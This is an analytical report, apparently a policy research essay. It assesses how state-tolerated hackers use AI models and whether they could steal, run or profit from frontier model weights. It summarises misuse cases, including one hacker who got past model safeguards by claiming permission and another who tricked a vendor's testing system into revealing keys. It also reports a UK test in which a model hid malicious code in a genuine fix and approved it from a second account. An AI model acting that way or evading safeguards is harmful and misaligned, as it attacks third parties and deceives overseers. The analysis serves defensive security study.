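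Dream did not name the government. A day later, Taiwan confirmed that an AI-driven campaign had targeted it in July, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. Taiwan's statement did not mention China. According to WDEZ, the ministry said the attackers had combined manual work with help from agents such as Open Claw, which gives people a larger part than the word "autonomous" suggests. Both descriptions could be accurate if people prepared the attack and stepped in at certain points while agents did most of the work in between.

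The evidence about who did it is weak. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* notes that only Dream has published a technical and linguistic analysis of the attackers' files, and that no second security company has confirmed a link to a particular Chinese state body. Tenable weighed three explanations: a state operation, a contractor or patriotic hacker close to the state, and someone else trying to frame China. It favored the contractor or patriotic hacker, with a state operation close behind.

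If Tenable is right, the attack may be an example of contract hacking. Personnel records and passwords are useful to an intelligence service, and i-Soon's business shows that a company might steal them before finding a buyer. But an informed guess based on one company's analysis does not establish that there was a buyer, let alone who it was.

### Hackers who used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes in unusual detail how hackers used Claude, the company's hosted model. It covers cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The hackers used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards.

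| Hackers | Purpose | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian spies | Intelligence on Ukraine and military drones | Ran much of the operation, from deceptive emails to sorting stolen data | Chose each target and refined the instructions |
| A Russian-speaking criminal | Extortion, then access to AI companies' systems | Tested many targets at once, partly without supervision | Set the limits for each target |
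| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Extortion and the sale of data | Did nearly all the work in one 34-hour theft | Gave general goals |
| A Chinese-speaking team that included students | Spying and research into software flaws | Searched for flaws and collected documents around the clock | Built the tools and took part in break-ins |
| A French-speaking political activist | Exposing supporters of a political movement | Helped to find weaknesses and build a search engine for stolen personal data | Directed the campaign alone |

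The Russian spies were probably working for the state. Anthropic's evidence matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, the group behind the SolarWinds operation. The spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected their malware, AI agents rewrote it until it went undetected. Defenders normally gain some time when they learn to recognise a piece of malware, and this rewriting takes much of that time away.

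The Chinese-speaking team looks more like a group of people starting out as contractors. Two members were undergraduates in Hunan province. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was applying to another for a job in offensive hacking. In one month, their automated research found more than a dozen possible unreported flaws in network equipment. The team collected foreign military documents of the kind the Chinese state wants, but concentrated its hands-on efforts on victims inside China, which would be strange for a unit under government orders. The students may have been practising or building up something to sell.

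None of the three criminal or activist cases in the table shows that a state protected the hackers. The Russian speaker could be one of the criminals Moscow tolerates, but language is poor evidence of that, so this report says less about Russia's ransomware gangs than about Russian spies. *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says* (Geller, 2026) describes AI automating ransomware attacks. *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that Storm-3358, a financially motivated group, began using ARTEX against financial organisations in October. If criminals anywhere can use these tools, Russian gangs very probably can too.

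Anthropic argues that AI has removed the gap in labour and tools between well-funded state groups and individuals. CyberScoop summarises this as state hackers losing their advantage in skill. The cases support the claim about labour well. One breach went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, and one activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.

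These attacks are weaker evidence about skill. Most relied on stolen passwords, exposed services and unpatched equipment, and Anthropic says that none depended on an entirely new technique. A criminal who can rob many poorly defended companies at once still may not be able to enter a well-defended one. However, AI agents do make attribution harder, because one person using them can now run an operation large and complex enough to look like a state's.

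### What misuse reports leave out

A developer can report only the misuse it detects on its own hosted models. A hacker who runs an open-weight model locally sends the developer no data. Because of this selection effect, the reported cases are not a representative sample of hackers who use AI.

Suppose 1,500 hackers use AI. Of these, 800 use a hosted model carelessly, 200 use it carefully, and 500 run a model on their own machines. If the hosted model's developer catches half of the careless users and 5% of the careful ones, it will catch 400 careless hackers, ten careful ones and none who work locally. Careful and local users make up 47% of the hackers but only about 2% of those in the developer's report. Protected state groups, which have money and time for precautions, are probably more common among the hackers it misses than among those it catches.

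Anthropic has also studied 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Even with a sample this large, studying a thousand more banned accounts would only give a more precise picture of banned users, and would provide no information about people who never had an account.

Programs access a hosted model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer to bill. A stolen key lets a hacker use the model at the customer's expense and makes the requests appear to come from that customer. Several of the hackers in the September report used keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and the activist used them for an entire month-long campaign.

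Other observers' evidence fills some of these gaps. Security companies can see attacks whichever AI model the hackers used, but they often have to infer the use of AI from clues such as the creation times of Onyx Sleet's files. Genians had access to logs from Kimsuky's servers and could see preparations that no victim had yet encountered. That may be why Kimsuky seems more advanced in Genians' account than in Microsoft's ranking, which gives it a modest position.

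Published cases can also exaggerate how much work AI agents do for an average criminal. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel activity it had found and says the cases are not typical. The cases also leave out hackers whose AI use went undetected, so a reader who relied on them would still underestimate how many hackers use AI. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, but its safeguards may have stopped it or the company may have missed some.

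### What the hackers want from AI

In nearly all these cases the hackers used AI to do what they were already doing. TraderTraitor's recruiters look for people who can give them access to cryptocurrency. Russian spies collect military intelligence, and criminals steal data and demand payment. The simplest prediction is that a stronger model would bring more theft, extortion and spying, with fewer people needed for each operation.

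The Russian-speaking criminal is a partial exception. This hacker had been breaking into hotel booking and financial technology companies, and in one case sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of stolen data. The hacker then turned to AI companies with the same motive, because access to AI had become valuable in its own right.

The way these hackers use AI now is a less reliable guide to whether they would use it for much graver acts, such as mass violence. Hosted models refuse many dangerous requests, and a person planning mass violence has good reason to avoid a service that keeps records. This may partly explain why known state-criminal hackers have shown no such plans. Some users do seek more dangerous help, since Anthropic's report also covers misuse involving biology and conventional weapons. Still, a group that steals for a living gains nothing obvious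 from mass destruction, and a better model would not in itself give it a motive.

### Do they need a stolen model?

So far these hackers have managed without stolen weights. North Korean groups use commercial coding tools and free agents, Kimsuky has experimented with open-weight models, and the hackers in Anthropic's report did a great deal of damage with versions of Claude that weren't the company's most capable. Stolen API keys are also much easier to get than a frontier model's weights. Criminals collect the keys from carelessly published code and resell them, and buyers don't need expensive computers to run the model.

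A better model would not remove every obstacle, either. People still choose the targets, review the results and decide how to make money from them. The thieves who robbed the game Munchables had to return the coins because transfer limits kept them from moving the coins, and a stronger AI model would not have changed those limits.

But the Russian-speaking criminal shows that some hackers do want the newest models. After tricking an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys, this hacker attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The stated goal was access to a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. The hacker already had working keys to several companies' models but evidently thought a stronger one was worth the extra effort. The hacker tried more than a dozen ways to get access, and all failed.

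The attempt was aimed at using the model, not necessarily at copying its weights, so it is only indirect evidence of demand for a stolen copy. But it resembles TraderTraitor's thefts from DMM Bitcoin and Bybit, which also began at a supplier.

Hackers can lose their current access in the middle of an operation if Anthropic bans their account or a customer cancels a stolen key. Kimsuky avoids this problem by using local programs, but is then limited to open-weight models. A stolen frontier model would give hackers both privacy and the highest ability. Its extra value to them would depend on how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier.

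## Could these hackers obtain and run a frontier model?

North Korea's best hackers and the strongest Chinese contractors could plausibly steal a frontier model's weights. Most Russian ransomware gangs would probably need an insider, a state service or a seller to get them. Running a stolen model would be easier than obtaining it, because the hardware costs far less than the richer groups make from a single large crime. As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights.

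### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for judging such a theft comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which drew on interviews with more than 30 experts. It defines five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by how many people an attack uses, how long they work and how much they spend. Each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, at which a system would probably stop most attacks of that kind. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scale to the theft of research ideas.

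| Level | Typical attack | People and time | Budget | Security needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur attempt | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | A professional hacker's opportunistic attack | One person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | An attack by a crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people for several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | A standard operation by a leading state group | 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
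| OC5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people for years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The levels describe operations rather than groups. For example, a leading cyber power can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Money is only part of the definition. OC4 attackers also have state resources such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications, and OC5 attackers have skills years ahead of anything publicly known.

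RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to attack a developer and judged that attackers below OC4 probably could not carry out eight of them. SL4 therefore requires much stronger defences than SL3. A system needs two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 the researchers thought no developer could yet achieve SL5.

The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the upper ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scale is therefore more reliable for judging defences against ordinary criminals than against the most capable states.

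RAND's estimates are also for a single operation, and the risk grows with repeated attempts. If 20 crime syndicates each tried once to steal a model from a well-defended company, and each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, because a developer learns from each one it detects, but a gang that is safe from arrest can try again after it fails.

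### Where the three arrangements fit

TraderTraitor's largest thefts fit OC4. The group belongs to an intelligence service and spent more than four months preparing to rob Binance. RAND cites a 2015 BBC report for an estimate that North Korea spent $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, enough for 40 to 80 operations at OC4's maximum budget. After the Binance theft, North Korea could probably afford an OC5 budget. But OC5 also requires exceptional expertise and infrastructure that takes decades to build, and the MSMT says only that the country's hackers are approaching the level of China's and Russia's.

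Most Russian ransomware gangs belong at OC3, whose definition includes world-famous criminal groups. The Russian state's toleration protects them from the police but doesn't give them new tools. A gang could reach OC4 for a particular operation if an intelligence service lent it staff or told it about unpublished software flaws. Evil Corp's alleged work for the Russian services makes that conceivable, but there is no public evidence that an ordinary gang gets such help.

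Chinese contractors vary more in capability. i-Soon probably belongs at OC2 or OC3, given its weak finances and its failed attempt to hack the US Defense Intelligence Agency. QTFY, which allegedly broke into NASA and attacked the US Senate, looks more like OC4. A contractor may also be less capable when it hacks on its own initiative, because a ministry has no reason to provide tools for a job it did not order.

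### Which attackers do developers say they can stop?

In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic said it had designed its security to stop most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excluded from that aim state programmes that specifically target the company and insiders with lasting access to the systems that process its weights. It also excluded about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop new kinds of attack.

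Anthropic did not name those ten groups, but the description closely fits a strong Chinese contractor and could also fit a Russian gang that gets real help from an intelligence service. Anthropic therefore does not claim to stop the state-criminal hackers most likely to be able to steal a model.

| Hackers | Likely level | Does Anthropic aim to stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| TraderTraitor | OC4 | No, if it specifically targets the company |
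| An ordinary Russian gang | OC3 | Yes |
| A Russian gang with an intelligence service's tools | OC3 to OC4 | Probably not |
| i-Soon | OC2 to OC3 | Probably, if it works without state help |
| A stronger contractor such as QTFY | OC4 | Probably not |

Until May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. Anthropic then changed it to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

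Little had changed by the summer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's review of the company's second risk report, cites Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer can yet stop states that use new kinds of attack. Anthropic expects the problem to get harder because it is adding computers at more providers, some with weaker security than others, and because models are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as developers block other ways of extracting a model's abilities.

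Anthropic is testing stronger security measures. By October 2026 it had built prototypes of isolated computing environments, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. It had focused on studying how much isolation would slow its work and had not added physical security to match. The company hopes to finish a broad set of security improvements by July 2027, but says it cannot promise a specific level of protection against future attackers.

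OpenAI's public position is less specific. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to "adequate cybersecurity protection", which leaves unclear which attackers the company expects to stop. The reviews that the *Financial Times* reported are more informative because they put both companies at or just below SL3.

Full protection against leading states is still mostly a plan. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* came out in May 2026, and IFP, a US think tank, has published a proposal for a national effort to reach SL5.

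### Ways to get a copy

A group that wants a frontier model's weights could steal them itself. Among hackers who steal for money, North Korea's are the best candidates because they are patient and good at getting into a company through its suppliers and staff. Anthropic serves its main models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so its security depends partly on theirs.

But stealing weights takes longer than stealing cryptocurrency. At Binance, the hackers needed only a few minutes of control over the service that signed withdrawals. A model thief has to move an enormous file out of the developer's network. One terabyte takes less than three hours to copy at 100 megabytes a second, but more than 11 days at one megabyte a second. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, which gives it more time to notice a theft. The developer still has to stop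 the transfer before it finishes, because a copied model can't be frozen the way stablecoin issuers could freeze some of the money stolen from Binance.

An insider could shorten the work because they already have access that outside hackers lack. RAND puts insiders at OC3, alongside crime syndicates, because strong defences against either take a comparable investment. North Korea, which already places IT workers in foreign companies under false names, might get one into an AI developer or a supplier. But a new remote employee would be far from having access to the weights, and Anthropic requires a second employee to approve that access. A long-serving employee who needs money or faces threats would be more useful to a thief, and a government can find and pressure such a person more easily than a gang can.

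A state intelligence service that had stolen a model could pass it to hackers. This is the most realistic route for a Russian gang, because the gang would not have to break into a developer itself. The service could instead keep the weights and let the gang send requests to its computers, much as a developer does with paying customers. That would let the service monitor what the gang did and cut off its access. A copy might also leak against the government's wishes, as some states' secret hacking tools have.

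Contractors might get a copy of a model in the course of their work. A company that steals one for a ministry can keep a duplicate without the ministry finding anything missing. It could then sell the duplicate to another buyer. i-Soon allegedly sold material from the same email account to two customers. Contractors also break into networks speculatively, so one could steal a model before any official asked for it. The main restraint on an unauthorised sale is that Chinese police can reach the company and would probably learn of the sale if the buyer were careless.

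Finally, hackers could buy a copy from whoever stole it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without enough computing power could sell stolen research ideas to someone better equipped. A thief might sell stolen weights for the same reason, but would be less likely to need to, because running a finished model takes much less computing power than using a research idea to train a new one.

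Banerjee guesses that a government might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights but doubts they would be worth that much. North Korea could afford that price, which is about 3% of the Binance money that remained unfrozen. It would be far too much for most ransomware gangs, which together collected about $820 million in 2025. But the price could fall quickly after the first sale because every buyer can resell the weights.

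Selling a stolen model is also risky. Developers can train a model to respond to a secret phrase, which lets them recognise a stolen copy offered to the public. A seller looking for several customers might expose the model to this test, while hackers who ran it privately would not.

A state service, a contractor working for one or a North Korean unit is more likely than an independent gang to be the first to steal a frontier model. Ordinary criminals are more likely to get a copy second-hand. In that case, a developer's defences against criminals would give little protection, because the criminals would not need to attack the developer.

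### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

The incidents that most resemble the theft of a frontier model were not model thefts. In March 2026, documents leaked about Mythos, a model Anthropic had not yet released. Some headlines described the model itself as leaked, including *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns* (Curry, 2026).

A month later, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic found a flaw in a data collection platform and used it to get an API key. The key let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the gap within 90 minutes of learning about it and says nobody reached the weights. The case shows that outsiders can gain use of an unreleased model through a supplier, though copying its weights would be much harder.

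The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. RAND's researchers noted that the most advanced intrusions usually go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts they interviewed said that most of the major state attacks they know of never become public. A thief who wanted to use the model privately would have reason to keep quiet, and a developer might not want to announce its loss. A group that sold copies widely would be harder to miss, so the lack of a confirmed theft is stronger evidence that no stolen frontier model is circulating among criminals.

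### The distillation campaigns

The nearest documented case is the distillation that the NSA, CISA and FBI described in September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of collecting answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges. The agencies consider this the core of the companies' development strategy. Moonshot AI, for example, allegedly used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

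The companies allegedly reached the US models through cloud providers, shared premium subscriptions and a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", which helped them get around restrictions on customers' locations. If a developer blocked one path, automated systems switched to another. MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into operating as if it were a MiniMax product.

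The agencies identify companies and models in detail but publish little of their evidence. Some of the dates are also careless. For example, the agencies list GPT-5, released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. The general accusation is still credible because developers can see large volumes of suspicious requests on their own systems. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

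Distillation is not weight theft because the original weights never leave the developer's computers. The new model has different weights, and it may match the original at programming but be worse at tasks the questions didn't cover. The companies also needed their own engineers and a lot of computing power for training, whereas someone who steals the weights gets the finished model. RAND lists distillation as an attack only because its study covered imitation as well as copying.

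The campaigns therefore offer some evidence that frontier abilities can spread without a break-in, but poor evidence that China can break into a frontier developer. Anthropic counts a distillation campaign as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and clearly improves another model at coding, hacking or biology. Its countermeasures include showing customers only summaries of the model's reasoning, but the company described them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

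A ransomware gang or a contractor like i-Soon probably could not train a competitive model this way. But it doesn't need to, because some of the accused companies publish the weights of their own models, which have some of the frontier model's abilities.

### What would it take to run a stolen model?

A model with one trillion weights, each taking up one byte, would need one terabyte of memory for the weights alone. To run the model at a useful speed, that memory has to be in accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. An Nvidia H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, so seven would be slightly too few and eight would provide 1,128 gigabytes. The remaining 128 gigabytes would be working space for keeping track of the requests the model is handling.

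Eight accelerators would be enough for a few short tasks. Running an agent for hours, or many agents at once, takes more memory. The table is based on the assumptions that a group would want roughly twice the minimum number of accelerators and that each costs $40,000 to buy or $4 an hour to rent. Actual prices vary, and the purchase price doesn't cover electricity, staff or the rest of the machines.

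| Size of the weights | Fewest accelerators | Comfortable number | Cost to buy | Cost to rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 terabytes | 4 | 8 | $320,000 | $768 a day |
| 1 terabyte | 8 | 16 | $640,000 | $1,536 a day |
| 3 terabytes | 22 | 44 | $1.76 million | $4,224 a day |

The smallest case could be the same trillion-weight model compressed to half a byte per weight, which usually reduces quality somewhat. The largest case may be closer to a real frontier model, since Anthropic describes its model weights as "multi-terabyte".

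North Korea could easily pay for any of these. In the one-terabyte case, the accelerators would cost less than 0.02% of the Binance money that nobody had frozen. A leading ransomware gang could also afford them, since the Colonial Pipeline ransom alone was nearly seven times their price. i-Soon might have struggled to buy them, but the roughly $140,000 it owed another contractor would have covered about three months' rent on them. A company working for a Chinese ministry might also be able to use the ministry's computers.

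Getting the hardware may be harder than paying for it. Sanctions and export controls restrict sales of advanced accelerators to North Korea, Russia and China, although a few dozen are much easier to smuggle than the many thousands needed to train a frontier model. The hackers could rent accelerators instead, but a cloud provider might notice them or hand the servers over to police. US agents seized the rented servers behind North Korea's FaceStealer scheme, for example.

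The hackers would also need engineers who can divide a model across many accelerators. Many people have learned to do this with large open-weight models, and the software is free. A stolen model might not work with that software, and the engineers would then have to reconstruct parts of its design. RAND's researchers thought a thief might be able to work out the design from the weights. If the files were encrypted, they would be useless without the keys.

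Kimsuky, whose servers contained introductory guides to running local models, probably could not run a frontier model without help. North Korea as a whole very likely could, since it has more than a thousand skilled programmers abroad. A gang or contractor would have to hire one or two specialists. For all three kinds of hacker, running the model is easier than getting it.

### How much better is it than a free model?

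In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) suggests that a stolen frontier model would add little to ordinary hacking. Uren cites an independent evaluation that compared Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from late January 2026, with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which had come out six to nine weeks earlier. Kimi was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting software flaws.

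The gap was therefore about two months for some tasks and longer for those that matter most in a break-in. This estimate comes from comparing one open-weight model with two closed ones, and newer models have since replaced all three. The security blogger who reviewed Anthropic's August report considered the open-weight GLM 5.3 as capable as Claude Mythos 5, but offered no test results. Open-weight models are probably still some months behind the best closed ones overall, and the gap likely varies by task.

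Many crimes don't require the best model. Uren describes an inexperienced hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, often with only vague instructions. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2's safeguards flagged only one violation and Opus 4.5's flagged nine, and the hacker got past them by claiming to have permission for the work. Uren thinks a free model running on the hacker's own computer could now do the same job. This is untested, but it is consistent with the fact that many attacks rely on stolen passwords and outdated software.

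A stolen model's advantage would also be temporary. Suppose open-weight models catch up with a closed model six months after its release. Hackers who get a copy running two months after release would be ahead for four months, and those who get it running a month before release would be ahead for seven. Unreleased models are therefore the most valuable to steal, and some never come out. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has a stronger model, Model 2, that it does not plan to release. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says the theft of that model would be "extremely bad".

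Stealing a released model can also give hackers more than its public version offers. Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable runs with more classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. A thief who copied only Fable's weights would not get the classifiers, and so would have the equivalent of Mythos.

A British government test in July 2026 gives some idea of what such a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, with their usual safeguards off and internet access on. In ten runs, the models took a total of 19 actions against real targets, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 hid malicious code inside a genuine repair to an open-source program and used a second account to approve the change, but it had picked the wrong target. A Russian gang could lose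 its protection if its stolen model made a similar mistake and attacked a Russian company.

Some groups would benefit much more than others from a stolen model. An ordinary ransomware affiliate who attacks poorly defended companies would gain little that a free model doesn't already offer. A contractor might profit more from selling a model than from using it. North Korea's thieves attack a small number of rich and increasingly well-defended exchanges, so even a modest advantage in finding new flaws could be worth a great deal. One more theft the size of Bybit's would pay for the accelerators in the one-terabyte example more than 2,000 times over.

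## Would a state let these hackers use a stolen model for crime?

North Korea very probably would, because its hackers already steal for the government and a better tool would bring in more money. China and Russia would have more to lose than gain by approving ordinary crime with a stolen model. But a Chinese contractor could keep a copy without telling its client, a Russian officer could sell access to one, and a leaked copy could reach criminals no state controls.

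### Reasons for a state to hold back

A stolen frontier model is most useful while its developer doesn't know about the theft. A government could use it for spying, military planning or its own AI research. Banerjee thinks using it for AI research could help a lagging country overtake its rivals. Developers would tighten security after discovering a theft, so a thief might get only one chance, though Banerjee would not be surprised if poor security allowed several.

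Criminal use makes it harder to keep possession of a stolen model secret because criminals attack so often. Suppose each operation has a 2% chance of revealing that the attackers have a stolen model. The risk of exposure is about 10% for an intelligence service that uses the model in five operations (1 − 0.98⁵), but about 87% for a gang that uses it in 100 attacks.

A state that gave criminals a powerful model would also have to consider the risk to its own citizens. Malware spreads across borders, and a model can select the wrong target, as Mythos 5 did in the British test, so the state's own banks or hospitals could be attacked.

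Hackers who want money have another reason to limit the damage they cause. A victim can pay a ransom only if it still has money and a working way to send it. North Korea would also lose money if an attack destroyed confidence in cryptocurrency, because the coins it had already stolen would fall in value.

The last two reasons mainly discourage catastrophic attacks. A state can rob one foreign exchange without hurting its own people or ruining the market. The strongest reason to hold back from ordinary theft is to keep the model secret.

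### Why those reasons may not be enough

A state has less reason to guard a stolen model once open-weight models start to catch up with it. It might then let contractors or gangs use that model while its own spies moved on to a newer one. Exposure would still damage relations with the country that lost the model, so this possibility matters most for a state whose relations with that country are already bad.

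North Korea also needs the money now. Its government would give up revenue by keeping a stolen model from its hackers, and foreign governments have few new penalties to threaten it with.

In China, the people who want to keep the stolen model secret may not be the ones who decide how it is used. A minister may care about relations with Washington, while a contractor's employee may be more worried about unpaid wages. i-Soon has sold the same material twice, which suggests that clients who want secrecy can't always rely on their suppliers to maintain it.

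### What happened to earlier secret tools

Governments have lost control of hacking tools before. The US National Security Agency reportedly used EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows, for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw. That secrecy supports the view that states keep valuable tools to themselves. But a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers got hold of EternalBlue and published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a patch.

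Four weeks later, North Korean hackers released WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to spread by itself. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The hackers demanded at least $300 per computer but collected only about $140,000 in bitcoin. WannaCry also hit Russia and China, the two countries North Korea depends on most.

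In June 2017 Russian military intelligence used EternalBlue in NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but destroyed data. The attackers planted it in Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread around the world. Its victims included Rosneft, Russia's own state oil company, and the White House put the total damage at $10 billion.

WannaCry is strong evidence that North Korea will quickly turn a powerful tool to crime, even one that could harm friendly countries. It is weaker evidence of how North Korea would treat a secret tool, because EternalBlue was already public. NotPetya shows that the risk of harm at home does not always restrain a state, though Russian officers may not have expected the malware to spread so far. North Korea's later thefts from exchanges were much more selective and earned far more, so its hackers may have learned some restraint out of greed.

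The attacks on Microsoft Exchange, an email server program, show how fast a tool can spread among hackers. A Chinese group began exploiting previously unknown flaws in Exchange in January 2021, and Microsoft released patches on 2 March. By 10 March, the security company ESET had seen at least ten groups using the flaws, several of which had started before the patches. Within days, criminals began using them to install ransomware.

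The United States and its allies later blamed the original attacks on hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security. US prosecutors say Xu Zewei, the contract hacker arrested in Milan, took part. Nobody has publicly established how the other groups got the exploit. They may have bought it, shared a supplier or developed it themselves, so the case doesn't show that a Chinese official gave it to criminals.

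Sometimes a trusted employee sells the tool. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, the hacking-tool division of the US defence company L3Harris. Over three years he stole at least eight exploit components that Trenchant could sell only to the US government and select allies, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. He sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that claims to resell exploits to customers outside NATO, including the Russian government (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*).

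Williams also took payment for supporting the tools after the sale and admitted that the crime cost the company $35 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*. In February 2026 a US judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and ordered the forfeiture of $1.3 million, cryptocurrency and property, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. If $1.3 million is close to what Williams earned, the tools sold for a small fraction of the company's loss, and an insider may sell a stolen model just as cheaply.

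The US Treasury says that the broker, Operation Zero, sold the tools on to at least one unauthorised user (The Hacker News, 2026).

The closest parallel from 2026 is Coruna, a kit for hacking iPhones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces its use by three sets of hackers in 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it. That summer, suspected Russian spies put the same software on hacked Ukrainian websites and delivered it only to selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, profit-seeking hackers operating from China had the complete kit of 23 exploits. They put it on fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency from visitors anywhere.

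The suspected spies limited their attacks, as expected of people with a secret to protect, but the thieves who came later did not. Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands but suspects an active market in second-hand exploits. SecurityWeek reports that the mobile security company iVerify called Coruna a nation-state-grade kit that mass-scale criminals now also have. Fifteen days after its Coruna report, Google Threat Intelligence Group published another on DarkSword, a second set of iPhone exploits that several groups had adopted.

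None of these cases shows a government deliberately giving a secret tool to independent criminals. North Korea committed the crime itself, and the other tools spread through leaks, an insider's sales or unknown routes. These cases therefore give more reason to fear that states will control such tools poorly than that Beijing or Moscow will decide to arm criminals.

### Weights cannot be patched

Software companies can make a leaked exploit useless by fixing the flaw behind it. WannaCry could not use EternalBlue on computers with Microsoft's patch, and Coruna does not work on the latest version of iOS. Many people install patches late, but the number of possible victims falls over time.

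A stolen model doesn't depend on a comparable weakness that its developer could fix remotely. Defenders can fix each flaw the model finds, but hackers can keep using it to look for more. The advantage it gives them shrinks only as other models improve and defenders use equally good ones to find flaws first.

A crime is also less likely to expose a stolen model than a secret exploit, and this weakens the main argument for restraint. Hackers have to send an exploit to the victim's device, where investigators may capture it. Google recovered all of Coruna partly because the thieves once used a test version that still contained the developers' internal names. A model stays on the hackers' own computers, and the victim sees only the messages and malware it helped to produce.

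However, a frontier model is harder to pass around than an exploit, which may fit in an email. The model's weights may fill several terabytes, and running it takes expensive hardware. A stolen model would probably spread more slowly than EternalBlue did and reach fewer people directly, though one group with the hardware could rent access to many others.

### North Korea uses a model it stole

If North Korea stole a model, the intelligence service that had it would also run the hackers who wanted to use it. The service would not need to trust an outside gang or ask another ministry to share the profit. The hackers would most likely use the model to commit more of the thefts they already carry out. They could search wallet software for unknown flaws, pose as many recruiters at once and move stolen cryptocurrency faster than exchanges could react.

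The hackers would still have reason to use the model quietly. If the developer learned of the theft, it could use its own copy to look for the flaws they were likely to find, and warn the exchanges. While the theft remained secret, the hackers would gain more from a few very large heists than from another attack like WannaCry.

North Korea might also sell copies of a stolen model. Levi (2008), in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, a study for the US Council on Foreign Relations, points to North Korea's missile sales and its help with a nuclear reactor in Syria. He thought no one could be confident that there was anything its government would not sell for the right price. But any buyer could compete for the same victims or expose the theft, so North Korea would probably use the model before selling it.

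Investigators would probably identify the thieves, since the FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft within two days. They would be much less likely to discover that the thieves had used a stolen model. Past penalties suggest that threats would not stop North Korea from using such a model to steal money. A threat of military force might deter an attack that would kill many people.

### A Chinese contractor keeps a copy

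The Chinese government would gain almost nothing from a contractor's private use of a stolen model. It could lose a useful secret and damage its relations with the United States, and Chinese companies could become victims. Senior officials who learned of the contractor's copy would very probably order the police to act.

The contractor's interests would differ from the state's. It could make money by selling stolen data, renting out access to the model or committing fraud, as members of APT41 allegedly did while also spying. An employee could do the same without the company's knowledge.

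Officials could reduce this risk by keeping the weights on a ministry's computers and letting contractors send requests to the model, as commercial developers do with their customers. This would be easier for a national ministry than for one of the many local police bureaus that bought i-Soon's services. It would fail if the contractor had copied the model before handing it over.

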